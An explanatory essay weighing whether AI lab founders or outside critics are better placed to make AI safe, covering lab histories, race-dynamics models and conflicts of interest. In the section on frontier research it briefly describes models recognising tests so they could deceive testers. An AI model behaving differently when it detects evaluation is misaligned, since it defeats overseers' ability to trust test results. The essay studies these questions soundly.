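# Founder naivety: whether the people who build AI or their critics are better placed to make it safe

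## The AI labs, their founders and the charge of naivety

Founder naivety is the charge that the people who started the leading AI companies sincerely meant to make AI safe but misjudged the pressures they would face. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI could do great harm and went on to build it, saying they would take more care than others. Critics reply that money and competition have since overridden those intentions, and some doubt that the founders ever held them.

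The dispute over motives rests on a practical question about whether builders or outside critics are better placed to make AI safe. Builders here are the people and organisations that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time, and they include founders and staff. Outside critics judge the labs without working for them or depending on their success, so people who have left a lab can count.

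### Three labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019), Hassabis described its mission as answering the world's biggest questions by "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". That description presents the public benefit as scientific and doesn't mention danger, but Legg had called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported his remark when Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for about $500 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up a review board for AI safety and ethics. Legg told TIME that he would often ask job applicants about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, to see how they reacted. Google still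 owns DeepMind, so the lab has no market value of its own. Hassabis now runs all of Google's AI work, according to Fortune (2026).

The sale to Google helped bring about OpenAI. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* recounts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded it largely to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis. The founding statement by OpenAI (2015), which the researchers Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed, described a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to the statement, it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

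OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The original non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares as of October 2025, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have probably changed those figures. The company was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

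Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had been vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The company dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. In its launch statement, Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" and promised to build models that people could steer, interpret and rely on, and to deploy them "in a way that benefits people". Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

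### Why frontier models cost so much

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this across trillions of words. Compute is the computing power a lab needs to train, study and run its models. Scaling means making models more capable by using more compute, data and parameters.

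A little arithmetic shows where the money goes. Engineers use a rule of thumb of about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 475 years to complete this training run, and 5,000 such chips would take about five weeks. If the lab doubles both the parameters and the text, the work quadruples. These are illustrative round numbers for one successful training run. The lab must also pay for failed runs, experiments and the computing needed to answer customers.

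The founders' fundraising grew in the same way. OpenAI's first backers committed $1 billion in 2015, and its founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that over the next few years. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 for "computationally-intensive research", then $580 million in its next round to build large-scale infrastructure for exploring and improving the safety of computationally intensive models. Its stock-market offering and accompanying private share sale raised about $119.5 billion, nearly a thousand times the first round. The buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

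Revenue has grown quickly too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports, citing the company's prospectus, that Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter. But the expected costs are far larger, as that title suggests, and Anthropic warned investors about them. The warnings also covered safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). So a lab that wants to train frontier models needs investors, paying customers or a rich parent company, and usually more than one of these. The dispute about the founders is largely about what they should have expected such backers to want.

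### Four explanations for one broken promise

Imagine a company called Harrow AI. In 2020 its founder promises outside testers six months with every new model before release. In 2025 Harrow releases its strongest model after three weeks of testing.

Perhaps the founder meant every word. She told her board the same thing in private and set money aside for the testers. But she showed founder naivety in failing to foresee that a rival would release a new model every two months, and that her investors would refuse to fund a company whose products were always half a year old.

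Alternatively, she may never have meant her promise. In 2020 she wanted safety-minded researchers to join her and legislators to leave her alone, and a generous promise helped with both. This is strategic deception, in which founders make promises or give warnings they do not believe in order to gain money, staff, trust or favourable rules. The definition includes warnings because a founder can also exaggerate a danger, for instance to make a product seem more powerful than it is.

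Or perhaps nobody at Harrow ever decided to break the promise. One year the company exempted minor updates. The next year it started counting its own staff's testing towards the six months. Then a manager shortened the schedule for one urgent release, and the company kept the shorter schedule. This is mission drift, in which an organisation gradually moves away from its founding purpose without ever deciding to abandon it.

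The last explanation involves companies other than Harrow. Five companies made the same promise in 2020. Four kept it, lost their customers and closed, and the public now judges the whole industry by the one that remains. This is selection, in which only the organisations and people who accept commercial demands stay at the frontier, whatever anyone intends. It can also happen inside a single company, when employees who insist on six months resign and those who accept three weeks take over their jobs.

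Harrow's record looks the same to outsiders in every version, a promise followed by an early release, so an investigator would need different evidence to test each one. Private letters from 2020 would help distinguish a sincere founder from a deceitful one. A series of small policy changes would suggest drift. To test for selection, the investigator would have to find out what happened to the four companies that closed, since the founder's letters would be of little use. The explanations can also all be true, because a naive founder may lead a company that drifts for years in an industry where caution is a disadvantage.

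The differences matter because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If founders were naive, wiser founders or commitments that bound them in advance might have helped. If they lied, the public needs disclosure and penalties. If selection was the main cause, replacing the founders would change very little, and only rules that bind every lab at once would make much difference.

Real cases are less clear-cut than Harrow. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, posted a copy of OpenAI's founding announcement on the day it came out. That copy, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), includes the statement that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now lacks the word "safely". A critic could read the difference as a small case of drift, or as something worse, but an editor could just as well have been tidying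 the sentence, and the two texts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Vague promises cause a similar difficulty. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, yet AGI has no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines it by "economically valuable work" and Google by "most cognitive tasks", and describes such definitions as political instruments that help to legitimise each company's business. Whatever the motive, an outsider will struggle to show that a company has broken a promise when the company itself defines the promise's central term.

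"Founder naivety" is a label for a dispute, not an established theory. People carry on the dispute in books, court filings, forum posts and interviews, and they switch from one explanation to another, often within a paragraph. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, shows how the same story can support several explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations' page for the book includes the remark that inventors believe they control their technology when often it controls them, which is close to the charge of naivety. *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, highlights Mallaby's conclusion that the incentives for going slowly "crumbled" once consumers had taken up ChatGPT, which is closer to selection. The Wire's review, *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, focuses on the failure of successive governance experiments at both DeepMind and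 OpenAI.

Others make the accusation more bluntly. Axios describes an industry that has "drifted" from an altruistic origin story. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders in court of betraying a shared vision. A judge dismissed the claim in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* says that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that Google would not allow certain military uses of its AI, and that Google now allows them. The post calls this "a cautionary tale" but does not decide whether Hassabis, Google or the industry was at fault.

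Interviews with Demis Hassabis complicate the simplest version of the charge, that founders did not see the AI race coming. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) recalls that he advised against "moving fast and breaking things" in November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Some months later he told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Hassabis had warned of the race before he joined it, though he may still have misjudged how little freedom it would leave him.

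Critics, like founders, may be self-interested or naive. Musk, for example, runs a competing AI company, xAI, and a critic with no financial stake may still be naive about what regulators or universities could have done in the labs' place.

### Four tasks in making AI safe

Agreement about the founders' motives would not show who is better placed to make AI safe, because that work includes several jobs: foreseeing a danger, detecting it in a real system, fixing it, and deciding whether to stop. For example, if the danger is that a model might give useful help to a person planning a biological attack, who is best placed to do each job?

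Foreseeing it takes knowledge of biology and some imagination, but no compute. A university microbiologist or a founder could do it years before any such model existed. Legg gave his 2011 warning when his start-up was about a year old.

Detection requires access to the model, because testers must put hard questions to it, preferably before the lab has trained it to refuse them, and then judge whether the answers would really help an attacker. A lab's staff have the model first and know it best, but they may lack expertise in biology and be reluctant to find a fault that would delay a release. A third-party audit, in which a body the lab does not control examines its models or practices, can supply both the expertise and the independence if the lab grants enough access. Ordinary users sometimes find faults that neither staff nor auditors thought to test for.

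The clearest advantage builders have over critics is that they can fix their own models. An academic may publish a better method of training models to refuse harmful requests, but if a company keeps its model's parameters private, only the company can apply the method to that model. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can fix it too, though others can then undo the fix.

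Technical knowledge helps in deciding whether to stop, but the decision also involves weighing benefits and harms for people who have no say in the company. The insiders who know most may also have the most to lose from stopping. AP reported that Brockman, now OpenAI's president, disclosed in court that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion. That is a reason to want somebody else involved in the decision, though it does not prove that his judgement is bad.

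OpenAI's structure makes some allowance for this. A safety and security committee of the non-profit oversees the whole organisation, and under the arrangements OpenAI announced in October 2025, its chair, Zico Kolter, has no vote on the company's board. But all the other directors of the Foundation at that time were to sit on both boards, so there was little separation between them. A critic with no shares can call for a halt more freely than Brockman can, but may know too little about the model to say when one is needed. A government may also lack that knowledge, though it has the power to impose a halt, which critics usually don't.

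A lab's skill at fixing its models is therefore weak evidence that its leaders will know when to stop building them, and a critic who foresaw a danger long ago may not know how to remove it.

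## The case that builders are best placed to make AI safe

Builders usually start from the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not cautious people work on it. If that is right, cautious people may as well help build it, an argument usually shortened to "better us than them". In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic described its position as "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers.

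The bet depends on several claims. Powerful AI will arrive no matter who declines to build it. Some of its dangers appear only in frontier models, and researchers must test safety methods on those same models. A careful lab at the frontier can also set norms for its rivals and keep lawmakers informed. Someone could accept the claims about research and still reject the bet, because a careful lab may also make the danger arrive sooner.

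### Whether abstaining would change anything

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that if one company held back, its rivals would finish the work "nearly as fast". Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop too. He thought a slight moderation was possible, because democracies could deny China and other autocracies the chips they need, gain a few years' lead, and spend some of it building more carefully.

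One company's absence would plausibly matter little today. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes could never have paid for a frontier model, so the count exaggerates the competition. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all compete to build frontier models, as do Chinese labs.

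Each lab can truthfully say that the others would go on without it, but it is much less clear that nothing would change if they all held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual picture, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper disputes this picture, arguing that racing also raises the danger to the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, a lab that joins the race because others are racing is part of the reason they race.

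Anthropic's position changed during 2026. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called for a mechanism that would let governments and leading developers slow down or pause together, Quartz (2026) reported. In September, Amodei described the speed of progress as a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Sam Altman backed him and promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Amodei also wanted a waiver from US antitrust law to let the companies coordinate.

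So in about eight months, a slowdown went from untenable to something two fierce rivals would endorse. Endorsing one is the easy part, as the rest of the title of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out, and neither man can speak for China. Still, "coming regardless" seems more like a forecast about whether people will cooperate than a fact about the technology. That forecast is strong if one lab slows down alone, but a good deal weaker if all of them do.

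### Why safety researchers want frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest argument that safety research needs the largest models. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow, and that the most serious faults may arise only in systems close to human ability. For example, a model must be able to recognise a test before it can deceive a tester, so researchers can't find this fault in models too weak to recognise one. Amodei reports that Anthropic found one of its 2025 models could sometimes recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

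Some safety methods also work only with capable models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles, and then trains on the results. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Small models criticise and argue badly, so a failed trial on one reveals little about the method. Researchers also need to know whether a method that works now will still work on a model ten times larger. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

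These are good reasons to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but they are reasons to build such models only if access is hard to get any other way. An outside institute with full access and enough compute could run most of the same experiments. Builders reply that somebody must also put the results into real products quickly, which takes people who know the systems well. That is a fair argument for relying on builders to fix models, but a weaker one for relying on them to detect faults. Anthropic itself planned to train deception and similar traits deliberately into models too small to do harm, so even the company did not think that all useful work required frontier models.

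Anthropic openly acknowledged the main drawback, writing that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. Its first attempt to balance the two involved a real sacrifice. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it for research until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. A lab that holds back in this way gives the world some extra time, but only until a competitor releases a comparable model.

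Anthropic also described what it would do if the problem proved too hard. It considered three kinds of future. In optimistic ones, existing methods are nearly good enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but hard work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's role would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop such systems from being developed.

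Without this plan, the case for building would have no answer to the possibility that safe superhuman AI cannot exist. But Anthropic conceded that a pessimistic future might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems had arrived. By then the company raising the alarm would depend for its income on the technology it was warning about. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders or staff, or how the company's actions would affect other labs. Anthropic did acknowledge, more narrowly, that its work on AI might have biased its view of how fast progress would be.

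### Norms and laws

One argument for builders is that they can influence other labs. OpenAI made this argument in its 2018 Charter, writing that to affect how AGI changes society, it "must be on the cutting edge", because advocacy on policy and safety alone would be insufficient. A leading lab has customers, talented staff and results that rivals want to copy, all of which an advocacy group lacks.

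There is some evidence for this. Amodei says other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, and Altman's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment is the kind of imitation the theory predicts. Anthropic also supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain level of compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks. The government could then block a model's release. He compared this to how aviation authorities treat aircraft.

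Amodei explained that Anthropic had not asked for such rules earlier because laws written too soon would have targeted the wrong risks. The company had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up nearly all the effort while large risks were left out. An outsider would have struggled to learn that. But Amodei also had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. When a company objects to a bill that would bind it, legislators cannot easily tell whether the objection comes from technical knowledge or commercial interest.

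Amodei also doesn't think that a good example is enough. In January he wrote that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best behave well, and that "the only solution is legislation". He listed AI companies among the actors that might use AI to seize power, after China's ruling party, the democracies that compete in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Companies have the chips, the models and the expertise, and they could manipulate the millions of people they talk to every day. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could handle this risk. In June he added that neither companies nor governments could safely have full control of AI.

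That is unusual for a chief executive to write, and it narrows the builders' claim. In Amodei's version, builders should do the research and engineering, and someone else should have the power to stop them.

### The charge that safety researchers sped up the race

Anthropic's founders are awkwardly placed to argue that rapid progress was inevitable, because they caused much of it. In 2019, by Anthropic's account, several of them worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it is scaled up. The same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Amodei had also helped lead the work on GPT-2.

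Critics argue that these researchers showed every other lab what to do next by publishing their work. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying the GPT models, yet Google made chatbots an urgent priority only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On this view, people who feared AI caused products like ChatGPT to arrive perhaps a few years earlier. Some of them then left OpenAI and founded another competitor, which gave everyone another reason to hurry.

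The defence is that others would soon have noticed the same pattern. Anthropic points out that the compute going into the largest models was already growing about tenfold a year. But Google's slowness is decent evidence that rivals would not have done the same thing "nearly as fast" in 2019, when few people believed in scaling. It is weaker evidence about 2021, after GPT-3, and has little bearing on 2026. These researchers may have been wrong when they first acted on the belief that abstaining was pointless, and their own work may have helped to make it so.

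Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round, has answered a narrower criticism, that investors worried about AI should not have funded another AI company. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He spends his gains from AI on AI safety. He accepts that the criticism is fair if investors should choose as though everyone who reasons the same way will make the same choice, and he is unsure whether sympathetic backers helped Anthropic recruit. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly so that he would not become biased in the company's favour.

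Tallinn is convincing about the money. Investors have since offered Anthropic about a thousand times what it raised in that round. But in 2021, far fewer people knew how to train a model like GPT-3 than were willing to pay for one, and his reply doesn't show that the people with that skill should have started a new lab. Other defenders address this by arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work at the frontier, only people who don't worry will be left there, and the world will gain just a short delay.

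Whether a careful lab reduces risk overall depends heavily on how much sooner it makes powerful AI arrive. Suppose it brings powerful AI forward by a year, and an extra year of preparation would have cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. The lab's research and influence must then reduce the risk by more than three points to justify its existence. If the lab brings AI forward by only a month, the threshold at the same rate is a quarter of a point. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is about these quantities, which nobody has measured.

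### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the problem a mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The assumptions are simple:

- Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, which measures how fast it could go with no precautions.
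- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

Enmity (*e*) ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

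Suppose Alder has a capability of 1.0 and Birch 0.9, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. Alder starts by taking every precaution, so its safety level *s* is 1. Birch's expected payoff is 0.5 if it lets Alder win. It can instead win by choosing a safety level just under 0.9, which is worth almost 0.9 to it, so it does. Alder then cuts its own safety to get back in front, Birch responds the same way, and the cuts continue.

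They stop when Birch no longer gains by undercutting. If Alder's safety is *s* and its lead is Δ, Birch must go below *s* − Δ to win. That is worth the trouble only if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the most safety Alder can afford is Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. Here it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Alder wins with a fifth of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Both teams would have preferred Alder to win with full safety, which would have been worth 1 to Alder and 0.5 to Birch. They end up with 0.2 and 0.1. (Even lower levels of safety can also be stable, so 0.2 is the best case.)

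If chance sets the capabilities, evenly spread between 0 and μ, more teams usually means a smaller gap between the top two. For *n* teams, and enmity no greater than μ, the winner's average safety works out at

μ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) × [1 − (1 − *e*/μ)ⁿ⁺¹].

With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 42% for two teams, 53% for three and 67% for five. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and calls the result a race to the bottom on safety.

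The builders' case depends on where a careful newcomer stands in the race, which averages hide. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but a small change to their model gives a third team, Cedar, less of it, so that Cedar cares more about a safe outcome and less about who achieves it. Each rival then limits how safe the leader can be. The limit is the leader's lead over that rival divided by that rival's enmity, and the lowest limit is the one that applies.

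| What Cedar does | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enters in last place, at 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enters between the others, at 0.95, with enmity 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Enters between the others, at 0.95, with enmity 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enters just in front, at 1.05, however careful it is | 0.1 | 90% |
| Enters far in front, at 1.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Takes Alder's place, at 1.0, with enmity 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
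| Takes Birch's place, at 0.9, with enmity 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

An extra team lowers the risk here only if it opens a larger lead than Alder had before. A narrow lead raises it, even if Cedar has the best intentions, because Alder is close behind and willing to cut corners. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has pulled far ahead of the other in years, so a narrow lead is the more realistic case.

"Better us than them" is an argument for replacing a reckless team, not for joining it in the race. Even when Cedar replaces such a team, it does most good in second place, where its restraint lets the leader slow down. OpenAI promised almost exactly this in its Charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping, typically once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A runner-up that keeps such a promise has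 in effect no enmity toward the leader, so the leader can take every precaution. OpenAI has since left the promise out of its principles (Euronews, 2026).

Knowing more about rivals doesn't necessarily make a race safer. *Racing to the precipice* finds that information increases the danger. *Information Hazards in AI Races* revises that finding by showing that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close together. Publishing test results could therefore reduce or increase competition, depending on how close the teams are.

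The model leaves out things that matter to each side. Capabilities are fixed, so a new lab can neither speed up the whole race nor teach its rivals how to scale, which is what critics accuse Anthropic's founders of doing. The model also includes no government or auditor, and nobody in it can invent a way to be safe that sacrifices less performance, which is what the builders most hope to do. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) does include the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance as a factor in its model of a race between two states.

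Suppose, in the same example, that Cedar enters at 0.95 with the same enmity as everyone else and publishes a technique that halves how much safety slows every team. The smaller gap halves the amount of safety the winner can maintain without losing its lead, but the technique doubles it, so the risk stays at 80%. A lab in Cedar's position would have to more than halve how much safety slows the whole industry before its entry lowered the risk.

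The race in this model also happens only once, whereas real labs can adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed, while safety research gradually catches up. Faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back can both be stable, so what each firm expects of the other may decide the outcome. This gives some support to labs' efforts to set norms. But under one of the paper's assumptions about how danger grows, the firms may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI.

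### Skin in the game

People who trust the builders sometimes add that founders have as much reason as anyone to be careful, because if AI killed everyone it would kill them too.

Alder and Birch were in that position. A disaster was worth nothing to either of them, yet they still ended up with an 80% chance of one. A lab in a race is choosing between its own AI and a rival's, and both may be dangerous. Suppose its leaders think their own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 20% chance. If one of the two will certainly be built, winning looks like self-preservation. The rival's leaders may likewise think their own AI is the safer one. Both labs then race and cut corners to stay alive, and at least one of them is wrong about whose AI is safer.

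A risk that falls only on reckless developers doesn't always deter them either. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which careful players spend resources on safety and move slowly, while careless ones move faster but risk a personal setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives expected payoffs for a similar game. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. A player who is always unsafe expects 121.6 points against a safe opponent and 68 against another unsafe one, with both figures multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin. A safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4 points.

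At a 40% risk of ruin, a player facing a safe opponent can expect about 73 points from being unsafe and 59 from being safe. Against an unsafe opponent, the player can expect about 41 points from being unsafe and 5.4 from being safe. Both players therefore choose to be unsafe and expect about 41 points each, although they would expect 59 each if both were safe. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, this is the only stable outcome until the risk of ruin reaches about 51%. Above that, it is also stable for both to be safe, though it remains stable for both to be unsafe up to about 92%.

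Real people may fear death more than these players fear losing their points, and they can make conditional promises, such as to stay safe as long as the other side does. Both would help, but governments may be under similar pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

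A founder's stake also differs from everyone else's. In a catastrophe he would lose his life like anyone else, but if AI goes well he may gain billions of dollars and a place in history. A founder who expects AI to cure the diseases of old age might reasonably accept odds for himself that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse.

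## The case that outside critics are better placed

A founder who stands to gain billions if AI goes well has a conflict of interest, because that private stake could sway decisions that affect other people. Under an old legal maxim, nobody should judge their own case. A judge who owns shares in a company hands its lawsuits to a colleague even if everyone in court trusts her, because nobody else can tell whether the shares swayed her, and she may not know herself.

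Critics think the leaders of AI labs should do something similar. In May 2023 several of these leaders signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that the signatories wanted both to profit from bringing people fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters".

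### How honest people misjudge

A conflict of interest can weaken a safety test even if nobody lies. Suppose a test correctly fails a dangerous model 80% of the time. The release date is close, so the team accepts any pass but repeats the test after a fail, in case of a glitch, and holds the model back only if it fails three times in a row. If the runs are independent, the chance of catching a dangerous model drops from 80% to about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though the team had a plausible technical reason for every repeat.

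Status can work the same way as money. A founder known for running the careful lab has a reason to believe that the lab is careful, and so do the employees who joined because of that reputation. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* quotes the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic. He wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The letter was cryptic, so it is better evidence that he felt pressure than that any particular decision was wrong.

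### Risk without consent

Even an impartial founder would have no right to gamble with other people's lives. Lazar and colleagues asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating superhuman AI. The science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff argues more generally that technical experts cannot settle the most important questions about risk with their usual predictive tools, because those questions include who will be affected and how people should live with uncertainty.

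Every day people accept risks from strangers, such as other drivers, but under laws they can vote to change. Few countries have given their citizens a comparable say over how fast a lab develops AI.

This is a strong argument, but it is about who should decide, not who knows most. The public did not elect the critics either, so if it has the right to refuse a risk, a legislature or regulator should make the decision, with advice from both critics and builders. The critics' claim to be better placed must therefore rest partly on what they know.

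### Three kinds of critic

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio had spent his career mainly in universities. Both want governments to take the risk of losing human control of AI seriously. Neither needs a lab's salary, but inventors can be biased without being paid. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, suggest that the two men seem deeply invested in the idea that there is no limit to what their creations can do.

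Former lab employees have usually done less to invent the technology, but they know how a lab behaves when a rival has just released a better model, which a professor can't learn from published papers. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, though, and some still own shares in the companies they left. Some hope to make their old employer more careful, and others want the whole industry to stop.

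Other critics study the harm AI already does, or doubt that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is coming at all. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. Google said she had resigned, while Schneier and Sanders say it dismissed her for pointing out the risks. Researchers with similar concerns want regulators to deal with biased policing and hiring, and the traumatic, badly paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that systems based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks some of them are dangerous anyway.

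The groups overlap, since Gebru and Hinton both used to work for Google. Builders can object that critics in any of the groups no longer know, or never knew, what happens inside a frontier lab.

### How much an outsider can know

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) asked who should contribute to technical decisions that affect the public. Their colleagues had shown that people without scientific qualifications can also have relevant knowledge, but sociologists had no principled way to decide which of these people to include. Collins and Evans therefore proposed sorting people by their experience instead of their formal qualifications.

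They began with their own work. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists has no expertise in physics and can't discuss it usefully. After enough time among physicists, she may gain *interactional expertise*, which lets her have interesting conversations with them about the field and analyse what they do. She will rarely gain *contributory expertise*, the kind she would need to do physics herself.

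Their main example comes from sheep farming. In 1986 the Chernobyl disaster dropped radioactive fallout on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and government scientists advised farmers there on what to do with their sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne had found that the farmers knew a great deal about how the sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on those hills. They also had decades of experience with a nearby nuclear plant, but the scientists were reluctant to listen to them.

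Collins and Evans concluded that the farmers had no formal qualifications but did have contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists. The best advice would have combined both groups' expertise. This required only one side to have enough interactional expertise to understand the other, and the scientists could have acquired it. If they were unwilling, a mediator who understood both sides, such as a Greenpeace scientist, could have represented the farmers.

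Builders are not the only people who can judge AI. A journalist or civil servant who spends years among AI researchers can learn to follow their arguments and notice the weak ones. People who have watched an AI system at work in a hospital or welfare office may know about faults that nobody at the lab has thought to ask about, just as the Cumbrian farmers knew things about sheep that scientists had not asked them.

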